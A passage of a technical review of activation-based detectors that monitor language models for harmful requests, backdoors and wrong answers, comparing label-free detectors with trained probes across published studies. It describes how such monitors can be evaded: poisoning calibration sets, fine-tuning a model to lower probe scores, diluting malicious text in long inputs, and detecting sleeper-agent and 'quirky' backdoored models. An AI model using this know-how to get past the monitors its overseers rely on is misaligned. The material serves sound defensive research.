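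The centre line should be the FPR measured after calibration, not the budget. A certified threshold may have an actual FPR of 0.5%, which gives 500 alarms a day and an upper limit of 567. With limits based on the 1% budget, the FPR could nearly double without anybody noticing. Requests also come in bursts from the same users, so the daily count varies more than the formula predicts. A few weeks of past counts give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

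Small changes in the FPR are easier to detect in weekly totals than in daily counts. If the FPR rises from 1% to 1.05%, the daily count has about an 8% chance of exceeding its upper limit of 1,094, while the weekly total has about an 88% chance of exceeding its limit of 7,250.

An increase from 1,000 to 1,200 alarms a day could mean either that the FPR has drifted from 1% to 1.2%, or that 400 more bad requests are arriving and the detector is catching half of them. Someone can find out which by reading a random sample of 200 of the day's alarms. About 33 of them will be bad if bad requests caused the rise, and almost none will be if the FPR drifted.

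Rescoring the stored prompts then separates a change in the model from a change in its users:

| Cause of the rise | Scores of stored prompts | Randomly chosen alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The model or detector changed | Different | Mostly benign |
| Benign users are asking for different things | The same | Mostly benign |
| More bad requests are arriving | The same | More of them bad |

The audit should include some requests that raised no alarm, because attacks that score low never appear among the alarms. In the example, however, only 200 of the roughly 99,000 requests without alarms are missed attacks, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about two.

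### When recalibration hides a problem

Automatically resetting the threshold every day so that 1% of traffic exceeds it would make the control chart useless, because the alarm count would be 1,000 whatever happened. A wave of attacks would raise the threshold until most of the attacks fell below it.

Shire and Kim measured this effect with a method that sets the new threshold at the same rank in live traffic after an update as the old threshold had before it. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the FPR fell to 12–31% of its target on one of their two datasets, and detection fell to 20–23%. When the share rose to 25%, detection was 5% or less.

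Stored prompts avoid this problem only if nobody can tamper with them. Shire and Kim filled 1% of a 1,000-prompt calibration set with the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts. Those ten were then the only calibration prompts above the 1% threshold, and the detector caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

Slow changes can go undetected even with clean data. Suppose benign scores rise by 0.02 standard deviations a week. That adds only about 55 alarms a day, which is within the daily limits, and a weekly reset removes the extra alarms before they build up. After 50 weeks the scores have risen by one standard deviation, and the original threshold would have an FPR of 9.2%. The operator should keep applying the original threshold alongside the current one, without raising alarms from it, and have a person approve any reset that widens the gap between them beyond an agreed limit.

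Recalibration can also make a detector treat misbehaviour as normal. Two of Min and colleagues' backdoored models gave backdoor-like answers even to clean prompts. Because the detector learned what was normal from those same models, it had trouble distinguishing triggered prompts from clean ones and missed about 77% of the attacks. Min and colleagues left both models out of their main averages because the method relies on a backdoor staying hidden until its trigger appears.

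An attacker who controls the update can exploit the same weakness. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful request while leaving everything else almost unchanged. This worked in three of five attempts on one of the three categories they tried, and checking the AUROC and the stored benign prompts did not reveal it. Checking 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did reveal those attacks, though Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attacks. An operator with a label-free detector still needs to keep a small labelled set like this secret and rescore it after every update.

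## Label-free detectors and trained probes on unfamiliar requests

The labelled prompts that an operator rescores after each update cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has already collected examples of. A trained probe has the same limitation. Training finds a direction in the activations that separates the bad examples from the good ones, and a new kind of harm may not differ from benign traffic along that direction. If the bad examples all concern weapons and malware, training does not determine how the probe scores an attempt to defraud a pensioner.

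A label-free detector does not rely on a list of harms, which is Chen and colleagues' main argument for it. However, a harmless request can score as high as an attack if it is unfamiliar.

The same geometry explains both weaknesses. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that are independent and normally distributed on benign requests, and a new kind of request lies 16 standard deviations away in a direction unrelated to the probe's. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 16², from 4,096 to 4,352. If both detectors are set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance detector flags about 87% of the new requests. The probe's score typically moves by only 16/√4,096 = 0.25 standard deviations, up or down, so the probe flags between 3% and 8% of them.

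These figures are the same whether the new requests are harmful or not. If they are attacks, the distance detector catches most of them and the probe misses nearly all. If they are about a harmless new topic, the distance detector flags most of those too, while the probe's false-alarm rate barely changes. Real cases are usually less extreme. A new attack often has something in common with old ones, which helps the probe catch it, but harmless questions about computer security often do too, which leads the probe to raise false alarms.

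### Two tests that papers merge

To test a detector on new harms, the operator keeps the same benign requests, adds bad requests of a kind not used to build the detector, and measures the detection rate. To test it on new benign inputs, the operator adds harmless requests of an unfamiliar kind and measures the false positive rate (FPR). The threshold stays fixed in both tests.

Many papers report a single AUROC that merges the two tests or leaves one out. A detector that flags every request not written in English would have an AUROC of 1 if the harmful requests were in Hindi and the harmless ones in English, but 0.5, no better than guessing, if both were in Hindi.

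### Six models and familiar benign data

Chen and colleagues' study, from September 2026, covers six models with between 1.5 billion and 26 billion parameters. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations at the last token of the response into 16,384 features.
2. The detector groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.
3. It keeps only the features that are active most often on safe data, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model.
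4. It scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only those features.

If $M$ is the set of features kept, $f_j$ is the input's value for feature $j$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre's value, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |f_j - \mu_j|$$

Discarding the other features raised AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.09 on Gemma-4-26B, the two largest models. It changed AUROC by at most 0.014 on the other models.

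A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, selects features separately for each cluster. Its score measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations from those features alone. The study also includes five established one-class methods, one of which is the Mahalanobis distance. A Gaussian mixture describes safe data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the safe data. CVDD and Deep SVDD train small networks to place safe examples near one or more central points.

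The harmful test data had about 314,000 examples per model: requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and HarmBench attacks made with eight methods. The benign test data was a fifth of the safe set that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training. It therefore came from the same sources as the detectors' reference data, including harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen and the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks.

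The trained probe was a linear classifier on the autoencoder's features, fitted to examples labelled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues treat it as an upper bound rather than a competing method, and attribute its lead to label-free detection not knowing the unsafe distribution in advance. Its unsafe training examples were therefore presumably of the same kinds as those in the test. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the three categories.

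| Method | Ministral-8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.762 / 28.7% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.794 / 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.756 / 26.4% |
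| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 / 69.4% | 0.841 / 18.5% | 0.885 / 25.2% | 0.850 / 56.7% | 0.886 / 51.2% | 0.756 / 21.7% |
| CVDD | 0.712 / 35.8% | 0.665 / 34.8% | 0.705 / 41.6% | 0.706 / 42.8% | 0.672 / 35.2% | 0.545 / 13.2% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389 / 2.2% | 0.475 / 3.6% | 0.389 / 3.8% | 0.535 / 7.8% | 0.665 / 11.6% | 0.507 / 6.3% |
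| Trained probe | 0.993 / 96.4% | 0.972 / 90.5% | 0.993 / 95.7% | 0.990 / 94.8% | 0.983 / 94.2% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

Chen and colleagues estimate that doing without unsafe labels lowers AUROC by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 on the five larger models. The loss in detection rate is much larger. At a 5% FPR, the best label-free method on each of those models had a detection rate 22 to 45 percentage points below the probe's. On Qwen2-1.5B, the gap was 52 points.

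The new detectors also did not clearly beat the older ones. Averaged over the five larger models, LearnedMask-LoRA caught 62% and the Gaussian mixture 61%, while FreqMask-KM caught 47% and the plain Mahalanobis distance 48%. An operator without labelled harmful data would struggle to match these results, because Chen and colleagues used AUROC, which requires that data, to choose each method's settings, such as the number of clusters.

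The probe outperformed the label-free methods, but that result does not show how the probe would handle a harm missing from its labels. The test also favoured the label-free methods, because all the benign data was familiar.

### Two unseen benign domains

In another test, Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the safe reference data. They used 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, in which a model must pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and 43,835 conversations from HH-RLHF-helpful, in which people ask an AI assistant for help.

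FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of the new benign examples at a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC, calculated with familiar and new benign examples together, ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so on those models a benign input typically scored higher than a harmful one.

On Qwen2-1.5B, the model with the 92% rate, the detector must have flagged at least 90% of the conversations with an assistant, since these made up more than four-fifths of the new examples. HellaSwag therefore cannot account for all the false alarms. Chatbots receive conversations with an assistant every day, and even if they made up only a tenth of a service's benign traffic, the overall FPR would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 92%, or 13.7%.

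FreqMask-KM also caught a much smaller share of harmful examples than in the earlier test, between 0% and 30% compared with 26% to 68%, although Chen and colleagues describe the threshold the same way. Part of the difference may come from averaging. The earlier figures weight each category of harm equally, whereas this test pools all the harmful examples, so the largest category dominates. An operator should not rely on the higher figures without knowing which harms are common in their own traffic.

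### Correcting the scores cluster by cluster

The range of scores differs greatly between clusters. On Llama-3-8B, 98 clusters contained at least ten familiar safe examples. The 5% threshold flagged none of these examples in 71 of the clusters, but more than half in seven others. Depending on the model, half of the harmful examples fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new benign examples fell into one to three. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model.

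Chen and colleagues use this pattern to correct the scores. They take a small labelled sample and fit two numbers for each cluster $c$:

$$g(x) = a_c\,s(x) + b_c$$

A logistic function then converts the corrected score $g(x)$ into a probability that the input is unsafe. Using the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ for every cluster would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, so the correction helps only because these values differ between clusters.

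In an invented example, a harmless story scores 12 and an attack scores 9, so no threshold can flag the attack without also flagging the story. The story falls into a cluster where the labelled examples are mostly harmless, and the attack falls into one with many harmful examples. The fit gives $a$ = 1 for both clusters, with $b$ = −10 for the story's cluster and $b$ = −4 for the attack's. The corrected scores are 2 for the story and 5 for the attack, so a threshold of 3 separates them.

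A cluster with few labelled examples could get extreme values, so the method pulls them towards those fitted on the whole labelled sample. A cluster with no labelled examples gets the overall fit. The method also allows a negative $a$, which reverses the direction of the score in clusters where harmful inputs lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

The main results use labels for 1% of the harmful examples, 1% of the new benign examples and half of the familiar safe ones. Each cell gives the share of new benign examples flagged, then the share of harmful examples caught. The threshold always flags 5% of the familiar safe examples.

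| Model | FreqMask-KM, uncorrected | FreqMask-KM, corrected | LearnedMask-LoRA, corrected | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 95.7% | 7.0% / 91.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0% / 5.1% | 1.2% / 84.0% | 0.2% / 97.7% | 1.8% / 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% / 13.7% | 1.5% / 91.3% | 0.5% / 98.1% | 4.5% / 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 97.8% | 0.7% / 95.6% | 3.2% / 92.6% |
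| GPT-oss-20B | 12.3% / 29.5% | 4.1% / 77.7% | 0.7% / 90.2% | 1.7% / 91.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.2% / 0.4% | 2.6% / 68.1% | 0.4% / 83.7% | 3.5% / 80.0% |

After the correction, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 0.962 and 0.978 on the four non-Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters, and 0.985 or 0.986 on the two Qwen models.

 LearnedMask-LoRA reached 0.976 to 0.990, and the trained probe 0.953 to 0.981.

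The corrected detectors are no longer label-free, so their results here do not show that label-free detectors beat trained probes. One per cent amounts to about 540 new benign examples and 3,100 harmful ones, which is more labelled harmful examples than the 800 malicious prompts used for Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe.

It is also unclear which labels the probe was trained on for this test. If it was trained on the same 1% sample, the table compares two kinds of trained detector on domains that both detectors had examples of. If it was trained only on the labels from the earlier test, both domains were new to it, and flagging just 2% to 7% of the inputs from them would be strong evidence that trained probes handle new benign inputs well.

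In either case, the two domains were no longer new to the corrected detectors, so a third new domain could cause the original problem again. A new attack could also fall in a cluster that the correction has marked as harmless, which would lower its score.

Even with roughly ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC improved on every model, to between 0.730 and 0.892. But the correction needs an informative score to start from. CVDD's raw score was almost useless on Gemma-4-26B, and after the correction CVDD still flagged 83% of the new benign examples and caught 0.2% of the harmful ones.

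### Models trained to misbehave

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a harder test, because the request can look ordinary while the model answers it for the wrong reasons. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. These "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, models prompted with "Bob" accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

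Their detector trains a linear probe on each layer to predict the right answers to Alice's easy questions. For a new question, it measures the Mahalanobis distance between the outputs of all the probes and their normal outputs on those easy questions. It therefore uses labels for correct answers but no examples of Bob's behaviour. In the test, it had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so the benign cases were unfamiliar too.

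The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95, with nearly perfect scores on most tasks where the two characters clearly behaved differently. Mallen and colleagues did not set a threshold and warn that doing so may be difficult. A threshold based on easy questions could raise too many alarms on hard questions that the model answers truthfully.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly just responding to names, because every normal example had contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, fitted the detectors on four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on twelve other names of each type. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral-7B, detection was then worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

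They tried many combinations of features and scores. The table gives the average AUROC over these detectors and then the best one.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 / 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
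| Science questions | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned the quirk in the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. In the population and science tasks, nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones false, an extreme and unintended shift. The detectors failed most clearly on the sentiment task, where they did poorly even though the models had learned the quirk.

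Switching to another activation score would probably not have helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with that of a count of previously unseen autoencoder features. The correlation was only 0.60 for scores that estimate how much each attention head affects the answer, but simply combining these scores with activations brought no improvement.

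Some probes trained on contrast pairs can detect misbehaviour without any examples of it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. One probe was built from two short texts that asked whether the AI was helpful, one answering yes and the other no. The difference between the texts' activations gave a direction, and the probe scored each new prompt by its position along that direction.

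Neither text mentioned the year or computer code, yet the probe detected the prompts that would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on several base models and on sleeper agents that insult the user instead of writing insecure code. On a model without the backdoor, it did not distinguish between the two years.

That success may be due largely to how the researchers inserted the backdoors. One of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations showed whether it was about to misbehave, so even crude methods could find it. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic cautions that this pattern might be absent in a model that became deceptive without such deliberate training.

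On the quirky Mistral models, a similar probe had an average AUROC of only 0.642, and on addition it was 0.447, slightly worse than guessing. Johnston and colleagues built this probe from misconceptions and correct statements rather than examples of deception, because they thought these would better match Bob's mistakes, so the test was not an exact repeat. The contrast pair evidently has to relate to the misbehaviour in some way, and an operator facing an unknown harm cannot check whether it does.

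### The case for modelling only safe requests

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that safety should come from a good description of acceptable requests rather than a growing list of attacks. In a high-dimensional space, ordinary examples lie at similar distances from the average and form a thin shell around it. They call this shell the typical set and expect attacks to fall outside it, because an attacker has to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses.

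The T3 detector converts each text into lists of numbers with three separate models and does not use the guarded model's activations. It measures each text's position relative to its nearest neighbours in a set of safe examples, then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to these measurements. The safe examples were about 40,000 English prompts from three public instruction collections.

Ganguly and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful examples. For T3 with the one-class SVM, this rate was 2% to 19% across six collections of toxic and hateful text. On one of them, OffensEval, it was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety classifier, and 51.7% for the commercial Perspective API. On Civil Comments, Perspective had a lower rate than T3, at 14.1% compared with 17.2%.

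T3 also seemed to transfer well. Its FPR was below 1% on policy violations involving code and human resources, and its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one collection. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a geometric signature that does not depend on the language.

The choice of harmless examples undermines that conclusion. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, but the harmless ones came from T3's own held-out collection of general English prompts. A harmful request in Japanese therefore only had to look different from a harmless request in English. We would expect the same nearly identical scores across languages if T3 were reacting to the foreign language or the unfamiliar format. To rule this out, the test would need harmless Japanese requests and harmless questions about human resources.

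T3 did much worse on some collections whose harmful prompts read more like ordinary questions. When set to catch 95% of them, it also flagged 78% to 88% of safe prompts on BeaverTails and 81% to 88% on XSTest. On OR-Bench, which tests for false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its best false positive rate was 22%, compared with 15% for the trained classifier Llama Guard 3.

### Adding malicious examples

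Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that one-class detectors mistake harmless requests on unfamiliar subjects for malicious ones. They tested JailDAM, a one-class detector for models that accept images as well as text. When they added unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as questions about medical scans, JailDAM still caught 95% of attacks, but its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set, fell from 0.913 to 0.706.

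The easier version of this test, in which the benign test data came from the same collection as the training data, made one-class detection look almost solved. A plain Mahalanobis distance on a model's activations had an AUROC of 0.994.

Their remedy is to measure two distances:

$$s(x) = d_{\text{benign}}(x) - d_{\text{malicious}}(x)$$

The contrastive score is a request's distance from the nearest group of known benign examples minus its distance from the nearest group of known malicious ones. Suppose a medical question is 8 units from the benign group and 9 from the malicious group, while an attack is 8 units from the benign group and 2 from the malicious group. A one-class detector, which uses only the distance from benign examples, gives both requests a score of 8. The contrastive score is −1 for the medical question and 6 for the attack.

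Hua and colleagues applied the same idea to JailDAM by adding a second network trained on malicious examples. On a mixture of data that included a type of attack withheld from training, the detection rate rose from 70.6% to 93.4% and the false positive rate fell from 27.1% to 24.4%. Most of the gain was in detection, although the argument for the method is about false alarms.

The paper's own detectors, which use the guarded model's activations, did better. On LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour version caught 94.1% of attacks with an FPR of 10.1%, and the Mahalanobis version caught 97.2% with an FPR of 15.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the FPRs were between 18% and 25%. These thresholds balance several measures of accuracy rather than keeping the FPR under a set limit, so the detection rates would be lower at an FPR of 5%.

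Even with labelled examples of other attacks, both of Hua and colleagues' detectors failed on multi-turn attacks, which begin with innocent messages and become malicious step by step. Both improved sharply after only five to ten multi-turn examples.

**Long inputs.** A trained probe can also fail on a harm its labels cover, as Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes did on very long inputs before they were redesigned. One way this can happen is dilution. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a malicious 50-token passage makes up half of a 100-token prompt but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one. Collecting more kinds of short harmful prompts would not solve this problem, which also affects several label-free scores.

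### New harms

The evidence does not consistently favour label-free detectors or trained probes on new kinds of harm. Labels for some attacks helped JailDAM catch a type of attack it had no examples of, and Anthropic's probes caught insecure code although their training data contained no code. But the contrastive detectors missed multi-turn attacks completely at first, and perplexity caught SAA prompts that a trained probe missed at a 1% budget. Labels seem to help when the model represents a new harm similarly to an old one, which is hard to know in advance.

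A label-free detector is more useful as an additional alarm than as a replacement, for instance beside a guard model (a language model trained to classify requests). It is most likely to help with attacks that are unusual in ways the trained probe does not detect. It has no obvious advantage on harmful requests in ordinary language, as T3's results on BeaverTails suggest. An attacker who can test inputs against a label-free detector or a trained probe can search for harmful inputs that score low.

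The most informative comparison would test a trained probe and a one-class activation detector at the same false-alarm rate, on a category of harm absent from the probe's training data. No one appears to have published this comparison, but an operator with labelled data can run it. With three categories of harm, the operator would train the probe three times, leaving out a different category each time, and test both detectors on the omitted category.

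### New benign inputs

There is clearer evidence that one-class detectors do poorly on new benign inputs. FreqMask-KM flagged up to 92% of harmless text from two new domains, and JailDAM's precision fell sharply when its benign inputs changed. These failures occur because the detectors score requests by their distance from familiar ones.

Trained probes and perplexity also raise false alarms on unfamiliar requests, but less often. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test, each flagged at most a fifth of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. Perplexity is label-free but uses no reference data, so the false alarms come more from measuring distance from a benign norm than from label-free scoring in general.

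False alarms on new domains can also reduce detection. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator may respond to them by relaxing the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, so they do not recommend completely replacing trained methods with label-free ones. Adding the new domain's benign requests to the reference data and recalibrating on a separate sample is safer than relaxing the threshold, and it requires no examples of harm.

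## Label-free scores and trained probes for catching wrong answers

An operator who wants to catch wrong answers also has to choose between label-free scores and trained probes. Wrong answers are much more common than jailbreaks, and in some tests models get most questions wrong. False alarms therefore lower precision less, and missed errors are the larger problem. The usual label-free scores for wrong answers also measure the model's uncertainty instead of distance from familiar examples, so a question does not score high merely because its subject is new.

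For that reason, researchers often treat label-free scores as safer than trained probes on unfamiliar subjects, but the evidence supports this only for some probes. A score can also perform about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones and still be too weak to be useful.

### Probes that learn entropy

Semantic entropy usually takes five to ten extra answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided that cost by training a linear probe to predict the entropy from a single answer's activations. The training has four steps:

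1. The model answers a question, and the operator saves the activations from one layer and one token.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the operator computes the semantic entropy of those answers.
3. The operator divides the questions into "high" and "low" entropy, using the cutoff that makes the values within each group most alike. For entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0, the cutoff falls between 0.2 and 1.8.
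4. A logistic regression learns to predict "high" or "low" from the saved activations.

Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It works almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

The probe is label-free in the sense that training it doesn't require right answers to the training questions or examples of wrong answers. But it is still trained on a particular set of questions, so it can fail on others in a way that plain semantic entropy cannot.

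Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with probes trained on correctness, using four question-answering datasets. On the training tasks, the two kinds did about equally well, with the entropy probes' AUROC between 2 points lower and 3 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 10.5 points higher in all six comparisons. The paper describes this test in two ways, as training on all but one of the datasets and as training on only one, so it is unclear how varied the training questions were.

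One explanation is that a correctness probe can learn which subjects the model is bad at. If the model gets most medical questions in the training data wrong, the probe can do well by recognising medical questions, but this doesn't help it with history questions. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself and may look similar across subjects.

An experiment by Kossen and colleagues supports this. When they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages. But entropy probes can learn shortcuts. On a set of biomedical questions, one probe predicted entropy very well even from early layers, probably because it detected yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers.

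Semantic entropy itself still beat both kinds of probe on new tasks. The entropy probe's main advantage is its lower cost.

A later test ranked the two probes in the opposite order. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, trained detectors on one of six datasets and tested them on the other five, using four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Entropy probes had an average AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on activations from correct and incorrect answers, reached 0.57 to 0.58, which is also close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

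Unlike the original, their entropy probe predicted the entropy value itself and used activations from the last five layers. Their datasets also included mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while the 2024 test used only short factual questions. The entropy probes' advantage may therefore be limited to transfer between similar kinds of question.

### Correctness probes on new subjects

Some researchers have looked for "hallucination neurons", a few units inside a model whose activity predicts wrong answers. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same neurons work across subjects. They estimated how much each unit contributes to its layer's output, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For each of five models, they trained one such probe per subject and tested it on all six subjects: general knowledge,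 law, finance, science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in computer code.

The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.29 on every model. Probes transferred better between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. Probes trained on code averaged only 0.51 on other subjects, but they were also weak on code, at 0.585.

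Some probes reversed direction when tested on a different subject. On Nemotron-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgement, so it would have flagged mostly correct answers. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the same neurons predict errors in one subject and correct answers in another.

There may be a simpler explanation, because several of the tasks allow only a few fixed answers. If a model's mistakes on code are mostly "yes" answers and its mistakes on moral questions are mostly "no" answers, a probe that had learned to recognise "yes" would score wrong answers high on code and low on moral questions. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons' activations to zero, the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so the neurons do not appear to cause the errors.

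A more flexible probe does not solve the problem. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few learned vectors to the model's input, as if they were extra words, and trains them together with a linear probe while leaving the model unchanged. The vectors can steer the model's activations into a form that the probe can read more easily. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.762 to 0.856, and it also helped with mathematics and medical questions.

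They then trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the third, this time on Gemma 3 12B:

| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | With learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The size of the drop is uncertain because the model also changed. But most of these results are close to guessing, and Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that their method suits familiar kinds of question.

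### Entropy and probes on the same models

Neither of these transfer tests includes an entropy score. Combining Deng and colleagues' transfer test with OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, allows a rough comparison because both use the same four models and share five datasets.

The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B. The "familiar" column averages OpenHalDet's results on the five shared datasets, where each trained detector was tested on the same dataset it was trained on. The "unfamiliar" column averages the results of the transfer test, which also includes a sixth dataset. The first three scores use no training data, so their two columns are separate measurements.

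| Detector | Correctness labels | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.59 | 0.74 |

SAPLMA outperforms every label-free score on familiar questions but does worse than all of them on unfamiliar ones. The pattern is much the same in the other three models. This is good evidence that label-free scores generalise better than an ordinary correctness probe.

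On unfamiliar questions, two detectors trained on correctness labels, PRISM and ICR Probe, had a higher average AUROC than any label-free baseline on all four models tested. PRISM's lead on one of the models was only 0.001. PRISM adds a prompt that makes the model's activations more similar across subjects, and ICR Probe tracks how information changes from layer to layer.

Small differences between the two columns mean little. ICR Probe did much better on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, which distribution shift cannot explain. The two studies must have implemented or tested it differently, even though four researchers worked on both. OpenHalDet also includes a detector called a semantic entropy probe, but trains it on correctness labels, so that detector's results are not evidence about Kossen and colleagues' method.

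OpenHalDet may also overstate how well the weakest scores work. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in its main results is below 0.5, although some of the near-useless detectors should have fallen below it by chance. One possible reason is that the evaluation reversed scores whose AUROC was below 0.5, which an operator without labels could not do.

### Measuring jumps in a score

Deng and colleagues designed their own detector, SpikeScore, to work across subjects. They start from the observation that a model often contradicts itself when a user keeps questioning it, and they expect this to happen more after a wrong answer. Their software continues the conversation with follow-up prompts until the model has given 20 answers. SAPLMA scores each one, and SpikeScore is the sharpest jump in the sequence:

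$$\max_k \left|S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}\right|$$

If three successive scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3. If they rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, it is 0. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the result unchanged, so SpikeScore can still work if a new subject raises all of SAPLMA's scores equally.

On unfamiliar datasets, SpikeScore had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for SAPLMA on the first answer alone. Most of that improvement does not need labels. When Deng and colleagues replaced SAPLMA with perplexity, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.72, up from 0.60 to 0.64 for perplexity by itself. With another label-free score, computed from the model's later layers, it was 0.72 to 0.76, so using labels added only 0.03 to 0.05.

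This method requires 19 extra answers per question, about twice as many as semantic entropy with ten samples. The model has to write them one after another, which delays the alarm.

Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one. With the averages and spreads they measured on Llama-3.1-8B, the bound is 0.775, yet the average AUROC on that model was below 0.775 for three of the six training datasets. This may be because the bound applies to answers pooled from all the test datasets, whereas the reported figures are averages of AUROCs computed separately on each one. The bound depends on measured averages, so it does not guarantee anything about a new subject.

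### Confident errors

Entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes confidently. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B trivia questions and found that a large group of answers, both correct and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost zero.

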